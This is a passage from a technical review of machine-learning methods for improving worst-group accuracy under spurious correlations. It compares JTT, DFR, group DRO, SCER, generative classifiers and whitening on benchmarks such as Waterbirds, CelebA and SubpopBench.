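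JTT still needs group labels in the validation set to choose the stopping time and λ. When these were chosen by average accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, below ERM on both. A few labels are enough, though, as JTT reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 validation images and 76.0% with about half as many.

JTT's advantage over ERM also depends on how well ERM is tuned. In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, JTT and ERM performed about equally on Waterbirds (85.6% and 85.5%), and JTT did worse on CelebA (75.6% and 79.7%). Sampling the classes equally often, which needs neither group labels nor a first network, did better than JTT on average over the four datasets (76.2% and 74.1%).

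### Spurious features that a network learns late

Joshi and colleagues tested the assumption behind these methods on the two versions of SpuCoSun, in which the network learns the spurious object either quickly or slowly, but always before the type of place. Besides JTT, they tested SPARE, which clusters the network's outputs very early in training, and EIIL, which searches for the split of the training data on which an ERM network most strongly violates the IRM condition. The table compares the methods' worst-group accuracy with that of balancing the true groups.

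| Method | Object learned quickly | Object learned slowly |
|---|---|---|
| JTT | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| Balancing the true groups | 64.4% | 69.9% |

JTT and SPARE got worse when the network learned the object slowly, presumably because the early predictions no longer separated the minority examples as clearly. EIIL did not get worse. Balancing the true groups improved by 5.5 points, so the task had become easier for a method that knew the groups. Compared with that method, JTT went from 0.9 to 14.1 points behind, and EIIL went from level to 4.0 points behind.

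### Blurring the inputs of a converged network

Without group labels, it is hard to know when in early training to look for minority examples. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looks for them after training has finished. By then the network classifies nearly all of the training data correctly, so its mistakes no longer help to identify them. Kumar reasons that a prediction based on a rule shared by thousands of images is less likely to change when the image is perturbed than one based on a memorised exception. The method blurs every training image enough to remove fine detail but preserve coarse shapes and colours, then flags the images whose predicted class changes.

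On Waterbirds, the blur changed the prediction for 70.7% of the landbirds on water and 69.6% of the waterbirds on land, but for only 7.3% of the landbirds on land and 3.5% of the waterbirds on water. Kumar then split each class into flagged and unflagged images and trained a new network that sampled all four sets equally often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%. The same procedure with the true groups reached 85.8%.

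Most of the improvement was on waterbirds on land, where accuracy rose by 23.5 points. Accuracy on landbirds on water rose only from 77.8% to 81.0%, compared with 89.7% when the true groups were used. False alarms can explain the smaller gain. There are so many landbirds on land that wrongly flagging 7.3% of them adds about 255 images, nearly twice the 130 flagged landbirds on water. The new sampling raised the share of landbirds on water from 4% to about 9% of the images, and that of waterbirds on land from 1% to 13%. Kumar considers such false alarms fairly harmless, but they use up weight that the minority should get.

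The procedure's main attraction is that it needs no group labels at any stage. The evidence comes from one dataset and one training run. Kumar did not compare the procedure directly with JTT or SPARE, or test other strengths of blur, although the choice of blur may matter a great deal. A lake is still recognisable when blurred, but the shape of a beak may not be, so the network could simply be relying on the background. A spurious feature made of fine detail, such as a small mark on an X-ray, might disappear in the blur along with the core feature.

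### Environments from class prototypes

Minority examples can also stand out by their position in the representation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, flag an example if it lies closer to the average representation of another class than to that of its own. In their model with two classes, one core feature and one spurious feature, this identifies every minority example if

B² · (2ρ − 1) > 1

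where B is the strength of the spurious feature relative to the core feature, and ρ is the share of examples in which it agrees with the label. At 95% agreement, the spurious feature has to be only about 5% stronger than the core feature. At 60%, it has to be more than twice as strong. They use the flagged examples to remove spurious features rather than to reweight the training data.

ProME, from Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), builds environments from a similar measurement. After five epochs of ERM, it calculates each class's average representation, or prototype. An example's margin is its cosine similarity to its own class's prototype minus its similarity to the other class's prototype. ProME splits the training set at the median margin into two environments, then continues training with the IRMv1 penalty and a second penalty on the difference between the environments' average losses.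 Finally, it fits a new last layer to each of several saved versions of the network, using group-balanced validation data as in DFR, and keeps the version with the best worst-group accuracy on those data.

Wang and colleagues report that 68% of the low-margin examples on Waterbirds had a background that conflicted with the label. This figure probably comes from the test images, half of which conflict. It is too high for the training set, where only 240 of the 4,795 images conflict, so they would make up just 10% of the low-margin half even if the split were perfect. On the training set, the reported balanced accuracy of 0.74 implies that about 95% of the conflicting images landed in the low-margin half. The background then agrees with the label in about 90% of the low-margin environment and almost all of the high-margin one, much like colour in Colored MNIST.

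Group DRO would help little with such mixed groups. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the problem with two groups, A and B, and an attribute that is 0 or 1. In A, half of the examples with attribute 0 are positive, and all of those with attribute 1 are. In B, none of the examples with attribute 0 are positive, and half of those with attribute 1 are. If the attribute values are equally common in each group and A has weight q, the share of positives is q/2 among examples with attribute 0 and (1 + q)/2 among those with attribute 1. The difference is one half for every q, so no weighting of the two groups makes the attribute uninformative. Zhou and colleagues therefore also reweight examples within each group.

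ProME reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments. Its average of 87.0% is 3.1 points higher than that of the next best method with the same access to group labels, but the other methods' figures come from their own papers, so the comparison is not controlled.

The inferred environments may have contributed little to these results. On Waterbirds, accuracy across four variants of the first stage ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% before the last layer was replaced and from 90.3% to 91.6% afterward. Leaving out both penalties lowered accuracy before the replacement from 78.9% to 73.0%, but final accuracy was 90.7% without them and 90.3% with them. On CelebA, choosing among several saved networks instead of keeping one raised final accuracy from 86.9% to 89.3%.

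### Whether equal groups are the best target

Equal sampling, subsampling and most group inference methods aim for groups of equal size. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, asked whether this is the best mix to train on. In a Gaussian model with one core and one spurious feature, they calculated the adjusted accuracy (the unweighted average of the group accuracies) of the best linear classifier for each of many training mixes. Equal groups gave 92.1%, and a tenth of the mixes gave more than 91.8%, including some that were far from balanced.

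Their equations suggest that this is because the best classifier ignores the background when the two classes are equally common and each background is as common in one class as in the other. A training set with equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, and 90% of each on land, meets this condition as well as one with four equal groups. In this model, the correlation between background and label has to be removed, but an uneven mix of backgrounds is harmless. With limited data, an uneven mix may be harmful because the network sees few birds on water.

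The team then trained networks on 343 different mixes of each of four datasets. On a new version of Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 reached an adjusted accuracy of 95.3% with equal groups and between 95.9% and 96.6% with the best tenth of the mixes. Choosing the best of so many mixes by their test results exaggerates their lead over equal groups, so the experiment is better evidence that other mixes can match equal groups than that they can beat them.

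Choosing an unequal mix of groups can keep more data than subsampling them all to the same size. In one test, one class had 1,124 images on background A and 28 on background B, while the other had 6,404 on A and 1,444 on B. Subsampling every group to 28 leaves 112 images. Pan and colleagues instead chose a mix by following the gradient of the adjusted accuracy in their Gaussian model. They kept 190 images on A and 28 on B for the first class, and 209 on A and 27 on B for the second, so about 87% and 89% of the two classes were on A. Adjusted accuracy was 90.1%, compared with 77.7% for equal groups, though some of the gain must come from having four times as many images. The paper also reports a worst-group accuracy of 83.7% for equal groups, which can't be right, because the worst group can't be more accurate than the average of all groups.

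The same gradient can guide the collection of new data. The team started from three skewed group mixes on each of the four datasets and changed each mix step by step, either along the gradient or straight towards equal groups. After 15 steps, following the gradient gave higher worst-group accuracy in all 12 cases, by 1.4 to 12.2 points. The team had picked starting points where their theory predicted a clear difference, so the typical advantage is probably smaller. Calculating the gradient requires an estimate of how easily the network can distinguish the classes and the backgrounds. They based this estimate on an ERM network's accuracy on each labelled group.

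## Changing the representation through pretraining or a different objective

Group DRO trains the whole network, so it could improve worst-group accuracy either by producing a representation with better core features or by giving the existing features better weights in the last layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) separated these effects in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks with ERM, group DRO and simpler reweighting methods, then replaced each network's last layer with one fitted by DFR. Since DFR fits every last layer the same way, any remaining difference in worst-group accuracy has to come from the representations.

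### ERM features and group DRO features

The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Training | Original last layer | New last layer (DFR) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO with early stopping | 90.6% | 90.0% |

Group DRO was 21.8 points ahead of ERM before DFR and 1.1 points behind after it. The team ran similar comparisons on CelebA, MultiNLI, CivilComments, chest X-rays and FMoW, a satellite image dataset whose classes are types of land use and whose groups are regions of the world. After DFR, no method beat ERM by more than one or two points on any dataset. If anything, the comparison favored group DRO, because the team tuned group DRO's settings for worst-group accuracy but not ERM's.

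DFR also did not improve the best group DRO networks, except on FMoW, where the held-out images came from later years than the training images. The last layers of the group DRO networks were apparently already close to optimal. Early stopping and weight penalties also seem to act mainly on the last layer. On CelebA, training without a weight penalty gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before DFR, about five points below the best setting, but the highest after DFR.

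Two representations can do equally well after DFR even if one contains much less background information. That difference would matter to a developer who has no group labels and has to fit the last layer by ERM.

A newer method also gets good results from ERM features. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, keep the ERM network and add a correction to its class scores:

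f_new(x) = f(x) + AᵀVᵀφ(x)

The columns of V are the k directions in which the representations of held-out examples vary most, with extra weight on examples whose correct class got a low probability. Training adjusts only A, so the last layer can change in only k directions. Without group labels for training or tuning, the method had the best worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets and came within 0.9 points of the best on the other two. The competitors included methods that retrain the whole network, although many of the competitors' figures come from their own papers.

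### Architecture and pretraining

The choice of network mattered more. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 on each of FMoW and the X-rays. On every dataset except the X-rays, worst-group accuracy after DFR rose roughly in line with average accuracy. Convolutional networks and vision transformers showed no clear difference. The best network, a large convolutional one called ConvNeXt, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA after ERM and DFR. It had been pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, and then trained further on the usual 1,000.

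The Waterbirds figure is suspiciously high. To get so far above 93%, this network must have learned many of the wrong labels described earlier.

Much of the performance on Waterbirds also comes from pretraining. A ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-22k reached 94.0% with only a new last layer, and 94.3% after training on Waterbirds. Many bird species in Waterbirds are also classes in ImageNet-22k. Izmailov and colleagues therefore advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of how well a method learns features. On the other three image datasets, training on the target data improved every network they tried.

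They also compared ways of pretraining a ResNet-50. Networks without pretraining did poorly on Waterbirds and FMoW, but less badly on CelebA. Pretraining with ImageNet labels worked best, closely followed by methods that use no labels. Some forms of data augmentation damaged the features. Blending pairs of images lowered worst-group accuracy after DFR from 42% to 30% on FMoW, perhaps because satellite images contain a lot of fine detail. Erasing random patches hurt performance on Waterbirds, where a patch can cover the whole bird but seldom the whole background.

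Pretraining on similar images can help even more in medicine. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) compares starting points for medical image classifiers, with patients grouped by sex and age. It reports the following AUCs for the worst group, averaged over five datasets.

| Starting point | Worst-group AUC |
|---|---|
| Pretrained on medical images of the same kind | 0.782 |
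| DINOv3, a general image model pretrained without labels | 0.663 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.613 |
| Random weights | 0.498 |

All these classifiers were trained with differential privacy, which adds noise to the updates so that little can be inferred from a model about any single patient. The noise makes it hard to learn features from scratch, so the differences are probably smaller in ordinary training.

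### Gaps in recent vision-language models

Pretraining on much larger datasets has not removed the gap on Waterbirds. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, which learned to match images with their captions. They can classify an image without further training ("zero-shot") by comparing its representation with those of short descriptions of each class. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

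| Classifier | CLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 51.3% | 50.9% |
| Last layer fitted by ERM | 61.6% | 67.4% |
| Last layer, then whole network, by ERM | 72.6% | 70.3% |
| DFR | 91.3% | 92.2% |
| Last layer fitted by ERM, background always matching the bird | 24.5% | 21.9% |

Zero-shot accuracy averaged 74.5% for CLIP and 72.4% for SigLIP 2, and both had a gap of more than 20 points before training on any Waterbirds labels. DFR raised both above 90%, which fits the 2022 finding that the core features are present but carry too little weight.

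Zaazou and Thomas also found that these representations come close to adding up an object and its background. They pasted objects onto scenes and compared each composite's representation with the sum of the representations of its two parts. For networks of similar size, the average cosine similarity was 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, but 0.66 for DINOv2. They used this property to pretrain the models further:

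1. Paste a cut-out object onto many random backgrounds and average the frozen model's representations. The background parts average out to nearly the same vector for every object.
2. Train a copy of the model to produce this average whenever the object appears, whatever the new background.

After the extra pretraining, a last layer fitted by ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.1% with CLIP and 93.2% with SigLIP 2. Worst-group accuracy was still 91.8% and 92.7% when the background matched the bird in every training image, which left DFR no minority examples to use. But the extra pretraining used birds and scenes from the same collections as Waterbirds, so the models had already seen birds on all sorts of backgrounds. Training on the same composites with ordinary class labels gave only 71.4% and 76.8%, so the additional images explain at most part of the improvement. The method requires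 a spurious feature that can be cut away from the object, which rules out gender in CelebA.

### Questions about images

Results on Waterbirds reveal little about models that answer free-form questions. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) builds a test for these models from the mistakes of OpenAI's GPT-4o on existing multiple-choice questions about images. GPT-4o and human reviewers picked out mistakes that a spurious feature could explain, such as calling the weather rainy because someone is holding an umbrella in the sun. The team then generated images with and without the suspected feature. They kept a question if the feature lowered accuracy by at least 30 points in one of three models, which left 124 questions with ten generated images each.

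| Model | Original images | Generated images with the spurious feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

GPT-4o scores low on the original images because the team selected them from its errors. The other models' scores are more informative, and all 15 models did worse than guessing on these images. The gap between scores on these images and on the ordinary questions overstates the effect of the spurious features, because the ordinary questions are a random sample and may be easier for other reasons.

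Warning GPT-4o about spurious features raised its accuracy on the generated images from 42.9% to 58.1%. Training had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on generated images for some of the questions and tested it on the original images for other questions. Its accuracy on this test rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 14 points. These results date from mid-2025, and newer models have since replaced most of those in the table.

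Differences in a pretrained model's accuracy between groups can also be a poor predictor of the differences after it is trained on a new task. *From Global to Local* (2025) compares CLIP's accuracy at matching captions to images of men and women, and of lighter- and darker-skinned people, with the accuracy of captioning and question-answering systems built on CLIP. The group on which CLIP was more accurate was not consistently the group on which the later systems were more accurate.

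### Language models

There is less evidence on language models, and it is harder to express as worst-group accuracy. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) tests three Llama models trained on data with different amounts of spurious correlation. After direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, average accuracy on one instruction-following task was 40.1% at 10% spuriousness and 37.1% at 90%. The 70-billion-parameter model lost 4.2 points and the 3-billion-parameter model lost 1.6, so the larger model was no more robust on this task.

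*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models also rely on links between the grammatical form of a question and its subject area. Their accuracy drops when a familiar form appears in an unfamiliar area. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4o and Llama 4 because the researchers couldn't confirm that these models had trained on the relevant data. They also tested no reasoning models.

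### Contrastive training with Correct-n-Contrast

Another approach is to change the training objective so that the representation itself carries less spurious information. Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, proposed a method that needs no group labels in the training set:

1. Train a network by ERM with strong regularisation and record its prediction for every training example. If the network relies on the background, its predictions are a rough guide to the background.
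2. Pick an example, the anchor. Choose positives from the same class with a different recorded prediction, and negatives from other classes with the same recorded prediction.
3. Train a new network to give the anchor and the positives similar representations and the anchor and the negatives different ones, while also classifying them correctly.

For a waterbird on water, the positives are mostly waterbirds on land and the negatives mostly landbirds on water. The background then points the wrong way in both comparisons, so the network has to use the bird. With z for the representation, scaled to length 1, the contrastive loss for one positive z₊ is

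−log [ e^(z·z₊/τ) / (sum of e^(z·z′/τ) over all positives and negatives z′) ]

where τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. Suppose that τ is 0.1 and there is one positive and one negative. If the anchor's similarity is 0.5 to the positive and 0.7 to the negative, the loss is 2.13. Swapping the similarities lowers it to 0.13. The full objective is λ times the contrastive loss plus 1 − λ times the cross-entropy.

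The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.6% (97.3%) | 47.7% (94.9%) | 58.6% (92.1%) |
| JTT | 83.8% (89.3%) | 81.5% (88.1%) | 69.3% (91.1%) |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 88.5% (90.9%) | 88.8% (89.9%) | 68.9% (81.7%) |
| Group DRO | 89.9% (92.0%) | 88.9% (93.9%) | 69.8% (89.0%) |

Correct-n-Contrast nearly matched group DRO in the worst group. On CivilComments it did no better than JTT and had a much lower average.

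The method depends on the choice of pairs. When Zhang and colleagues chose positives and negatives by class alone, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 62.3%, about the same as for ERM. They also estimated the mutual information between the representation and the background, which is zero if the representation contains no information about the background. It was 0.002 with the original pairs and 0.484 with pairs chosen by class. Information about the type of bird hardly differed (0.356 and 0.359). On Waterbirds, then, the method removed background information without adding information about the bird. This is consistent with the finding of Izmailov and colleagues, whose test measures only how well a new last layer can recover the class.

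Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound for each class. The worst group's loss exceeds the class average by at most

B · C₁ · (average distance between the representations of two groups) + C₂ · √(8 · log(m/δ) / n)

The distance is between the two groups in the class that are furthest apart, B limits the size of the last layer's weights, C₁ limits how fast the loss can change, C₂ is the largest possible loss, m is the number of groups in the class, and n is the size of its smallest group. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. Bringing the groups together reduces the first term, but the second can be large. On Waterbirds, where the smallest group of waterbirds is the 56 on land, the second term is 0.73C₂ for δ = 0.05, so the bound guarantees little.

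### Penalising the spurious direction with SCER

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, use group labels to measure the spurious and core directions during training. Their method, SCER, calculates the mean representation of every group and then two averages:

- Δ_spur, the difference between groups with the same label and different attributes
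- Δ_core, the difference between groups with the same attribute and different labels

On Waterbirds, Δ_spur describes how the representation changes with the background and Δ_core how it changes with the bird. With β for the last layer's weights for a class and Σ for the covariance matrix of the representation, the penalty terms simplify to

L_spur = average over classes of (β · Δ_spur) / √(βᵀΣβ)

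L_core = average over classes of (β · Δ_core) / √(βᵀΣβ)

The denominator is the standard deviation of the class score. L_spur therefore measures how many standard deviations the score moves when the attribute changes, and L_core does the same for the label. SCER minimises

worst-group loss + λ_spur · L_spur − λ_core · L_core

The justification is a theorem for an idealised model, in which the worst group's error rate is typically Φ(½L_spur − ½L_core). If L_core is 3, reducing L_spur from 1 to 0 lowers the error rate from 15.9% to 6.7%. When there are only two classes and their weights are exact opposites, their contributions to the averages over classes cancel, so the penalty is zero however much the classifier relies on the background.

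| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | Group DRO | Best competitor | SCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 78.6% | 90.3% | 91.2% |
| CelebA | 62.6% | 89.0% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 82.6% | 85.6% | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| Colored MNIST, 80% correlation | 30.9% | 73.1% | 73.2% | 73.6% |
| CivilComments | 63.7% | 70.6% | 73.7% | 74.0% |
| MultiNLI | 66.8% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.8% |

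SCER beats the best competitor by at most 1.1 points. Its reported lead over group DRO on Waterbirds is much larger, but Izmailov and colleagues got 90.6% from group DRO with early stopping. The penalty's own effect is clearest on Colored MNIST with a 95% correlation, where adding both terms to the worst-group loss raised worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 72.8%.

The benefit grows when minority examples are very rare. At a correlation of 99%, Park and colleagues got 56.0% with SCER, 47.5% with the best competitor and 38.7% with group DRO. When they removed one group from the training set, SCER reached 59.6% and group DRO 44.1%. Reweighting can't make up for a group with no examples, but SCER can still estimate the effect of colour from examples with the other label.

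### Generative classifiers

ERM trains a network to predict the label from the input, so it can stop using an input once a spurious feature has given away the answer. A generative classifier learns the reverse. It models p(x|y), the probability of the whole input x given the class y, and then applies Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) ∝ p(x|y) · p(y)

The model predicts the class with the largest product. To assign a high probability to an image of a waterbird, it has to account for the bird as well as the water.

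Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, classified images with diffusion models, which learn to estimate the random noise in a corrupted image. They added noise to each image, ran the model once for each class, and repeated this with fresh noise. They then chose the class with the smallest average squared error in the noise estimates, to approximate choosing the class with the largest p(x|y). For text, they trained a small language model with a class marker at the start of each comment and compared the comment's probability under each marker.

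They trained the classifiers from scratch and chose settings without using group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy, followed in brackets by accuracy on data that resemble the training set.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | FMoW | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 32.2% (88.8%) | 50.5% (92.4%) | 27.5% (51.1%) | 53.3% (90.6%) |
| JTT | 32.9% (88.1%) | 42.1% (91.9%) | 31.8% (52.1%) | 55.6% (89.2%) |
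| ERM with balanced classes | 31.6% (90.8%) | 68.9% (94.1%) | 26.1% (39.3%) | 58.1% (90.1%) |
| Generative classifier | 79.4% (96.8%) | 69.4% (91.2%) | 35.8% (62.8%) | 61.4% (79.8%) |

The gain on Waterbirds is very large, but on CelebA balancing the classes did almost as well. With group labels, Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 85.0% on CelebA by applying DFR to a network trained from scratch. On CivilComments, the generative classifier's accuracy on ordinary data fell by 10.8 points to 79.8%, below the roughly 89% from calling every comment non-toxic.

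The image models also used some pretraining, because the diffusion model worked on images compressed by an existing encoder. When Li and colleagues replaced the encoder with a simple compression fitted to each dataset, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 61.7%, still nearly twice ERM's figure. The simple compression did better than the encoder on two other datasets, so Li and colleagues conclude that the encoder has no consistent effect.

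Classification by diffusion takes a lot of computation. With 100 noise samples and two classes, one image takes 200 passes through a network of 395 million parameters, compared with one pass through a ResNet-50 of 26 million. FMoW has 62 classes, so each image takes at least 6,200 passes. Li and colleagues call the amount of computation "impractically high". The text classifier takes only one pass per class.

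### Tests of why generative training helps

The team first measured the size of the gradients from individual CivilComments examples during training. Under ERM, the gradients of majority examples soon vanished, as the account of loss saturation predicts, and those of minority examples eventually shrank too. In the generative classifier, gradients were similar for both groups throughout training and grew slightly, because the model could always predict some detail of a comment better.

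Another experiment tested whether the generative classifier does better merely because modelling the text teaches better features. Moving the class marker from the start of a comment to the end makes the same language model learn p(x) and p(y|x) instead of p(x|y). This model's worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, about the same as the 35.7% from learning only p(y|x), while the generative classifier reached 61.4%. The networks were otherwise identical, so the direction of prediction seems to matter. However, the ERM classifier in the main comparison, which had a different architecture, reached 53.3%, so this test exaggerates the advantage over a good conventional classifier.

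Model size did not explain the results either. Larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds, and the ERM classifier for CivilComments had more parameters than the generative one. In a preliminary test on CelebA, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet did better than one trained from scratch but did not significantly close the gap to the generative classifier.

### When the generative classifier loses

Li and colleagues studied the limits of the approach in a Gaussian model. The core feature has mean y, the class label (+1 or −1), and standard deviation σ. The spurious feature equals yB in 90% of examples and −yB in the rest, and about a thousand other features are pure noise. They compared logistic regression, a conventional classifier, with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a generative classifier that fits a normal distribution to each class, using the same covariance matrix for both.

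At σ = 0.15, LDA put almost no weight on the spurious feature after 16 training examples, while logistic regression needed thousands to stop relying on it. At σ = 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression both on average and in the minority groups.

A calculation for unlimited training data shows one reason. LDA gives the spurious feature an influence, relative to the core feature, of

0.8 · σ² / (1 − 0.8²)

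where 0.8 is the majority share minus the minority share. The influence is 5% at σ = 0.15 but 80% at σ = 0.6. In the second case, LDA classifies 63% of minority examples correctly and logistic regression 84%. The spurious feature takes only two values, so LDA's assumption of a normal distribution is wrong, and this leads it to overrate the feature. With a reliable core feature, the mistake hardly matters.

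With limited data, LDA did better when the noise features were strong, because logistic regression used them to memorise training examples. When the noise was weak, logistic regression did better both on average and in the minority groups. At intermediate noise levels, logistic regression often had higher average accuracy while LDA had higher minority-group accuracy, the same pattern as on CelebA and CivilComments.

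### Whitening a frozen representation

A much cheaper change to the representation has a similar effect in this kind of model. Whitening rescales and rotates the features so that they are uncorrelated and all have the same variance. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show why this can help. Let v_k be a classifier's weight on the k-th direction after whitening and λ_k the variance of that direction before whitening. The max-margin classifier on the original features minimises

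v₁²/λ₁ + v₂²/λ₂ + …

A direction with 100 times the variance therefore needs only a hundredth of the squared weight to have the same effect on the prediction. Spurious features often have a large variance, which gives them an advantage unrelated to how well they predict the label. Whitening removes this advantage by setting every λ_k to 1.

Their theorem covers a Gaussian model with more noise features than examples. If the core and spurious features have the same noise level σ relative to their means, the spurious feature's influence after whitening tends towards

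ρσ² / (1 + σ² − ρ²)

times that of the core feature, where ρ is the majority share minus the minority share. The original scale of the spurious feature has dropped out. For σ = 0.1 and 90% agreement, the influence is only 2%. For σ = 1 and 95% agreement it is 76%, the same three quarters as in the best linear rule for average accuracy in the earlier Gaussian model. Whitening can't identify the core feature when the spurious one is nearly as reliable.

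Holstege and colleagues report that whitening also made linear classifiers more robust on standard benchmarks, and that it can improve DFR. Whitening needs neither group labels nor a new representation, but the covariance matrix is difficult to estimate when there are about as many features as examples. Some noise directions then appear to have almost no variance, so whitening greatly magnifies them. Holstege and colleagues limit this by adjusting the estimated variances before rescaling.

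## How the methods compare with ordinary training across benchmarks

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their own method against baselines they chose. In *Change is Hard*, Yang and colleagues instead tested 20 methods under the same conditions. Their benchmark, SubpopBench, has 12 datasets: six of photographs, three of chest X-rays, two of general text and one of clinical notes.

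For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, then trained the best one with three random seeds. They did this with group labels for both the training and the validation data, for the validation data only, and for neither, training over 10,000 models in total. Most of the image classifiers were ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet. The classifiers for general text started from BERT, a pretrained language model.

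### Results without group labels

Yang and colleagues regard the setting without any group labels as the hardest and most realistic. In this setting, methods that need groups treat each class as a group. DFR, for example, fits a new last layer on class-balanced validation data. CRT (classifier retraining), a method for rare classes, does much the same with the training data. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

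| Dataset | ERM | CRT | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 76.3% | 89.0% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 69.6% | 73.7% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 67.8% | 64.4% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 65.4% | 63.8% |
| MetaShift | 82.1% | 83.1% | 81.4% |
| ImageNetBG (changed backgrounds) | 76.8% | 78.2% | 74.4% |
| NICO++ (objects in six contexts) | 35.0% | 33.3% | 38.0% |
| Living17 (unseen animal subtypes) | 27.7% | 31.1% | 26.3% |
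| MIMIC-CXR (X-rays) | 68.6% | 68.1% | 67.1% |
| CheXpert (X-rays) | 41.7% | 74.6% | 75.8% |
| CXRMultisite (X-rays from two sources) | 50.1% | 61.8% | 60.8% |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | 80.4% | 83.4% | 80.2% |
| Average | 59.9% | 66.1% | 66.2% |

Group DRO averaged 64.5% and Just Train Twice 60.1%. Four methods did worse than ERM.

DFR's average lead over ERM comes from Waterbirds, CelebA, CheXpert and CXRMultisite. On the other eight datasets, it averaged 0.6 points less than ERM. CheXpert alone accounts for nearly half of the average gain, and giving the rare class more weight during training worked almost as well there (73.7%). CRT gained less than DFR on Waterbirds but beat ERM on nine datasets, compared with six for DFR.

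The averages are more useful for ranking methods than for judging absolute performance. ERM does not train on group labels, yet the paper reports its worst-group accuracy on MIMICNotes as 80.4% in the setting without them and 18.7% in the setting with them. On CXRMultisite, the two figures are 50.1% and 0%. The choice of settings alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

### Gains by kind of shift

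Yang and colleagues balanced the data separately for the representation and for the last layer to find out where the gains come from. They averaged the results over datasets with the same main kind of shift. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in points.

| Balanced part | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Unseen attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
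| Representation | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Last layer | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

The gains of 8.1 and 11.9 points fit the earlier evidence that ERM often learns the core features but gives them the wrong weights. When an attribute value is missing from the training data, there are no examples of it to reweight.

Yang and colleagues conclude from the 1.1-point difference that ERM's representation is not good enough under attribute imbalance. The difference is small, but their results with group labels support the same conclusion. Attribute imbalance is the only shift in MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR. Group DRO, which trains the whole network, raised worst-group accuracy from 66.8% to 76.0% on MultiNLI and from 68.9% to 74.4% on MIMIC-CXR. DFR reached only 68.5% and 68.9%. These figures are probably a little too high for every method, because the team chose the methods' settings by test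 accuracy.

### DFR on Waterbirds without group labels

DFR reaches 89.0% on Waterbirds without background labels, largely because the validation set's backgrounds are already balanced within each class. Balancing the classes therefore nearly balances the groups too.

Balancing the classes in the training set does not have this effect. The two minority groups together make up 5% of the data before and after balancing, although waterbirds on land gain weight and landbirds on water lose it. This probably explains most of DFR's 12.7-point lead over CRT on Waterbirds, and why Li and colleagues gained nothing over ERM by balancing the classes on that dataset.

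Group labels matter much more on CelebA than on Waterbirds because CelebA's validation set is about as skewed as its training set. Using group labels raised DFR's worst-group accuracy from 73.7% to 90.4% on CelebA, but only from 89.0% to 91.0% on Waterbirds.

The balanced validation set still helps new methods. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes POTER, which reweights training examples by comparing them with a reference set. On Waterbirds, POTER reached 90.9% with group labels. Without them, it reached 89.3% using the whole validation set as the reference. The paper attributes this success to a validation set that resembles the test set.

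### Choosing a model without group labels

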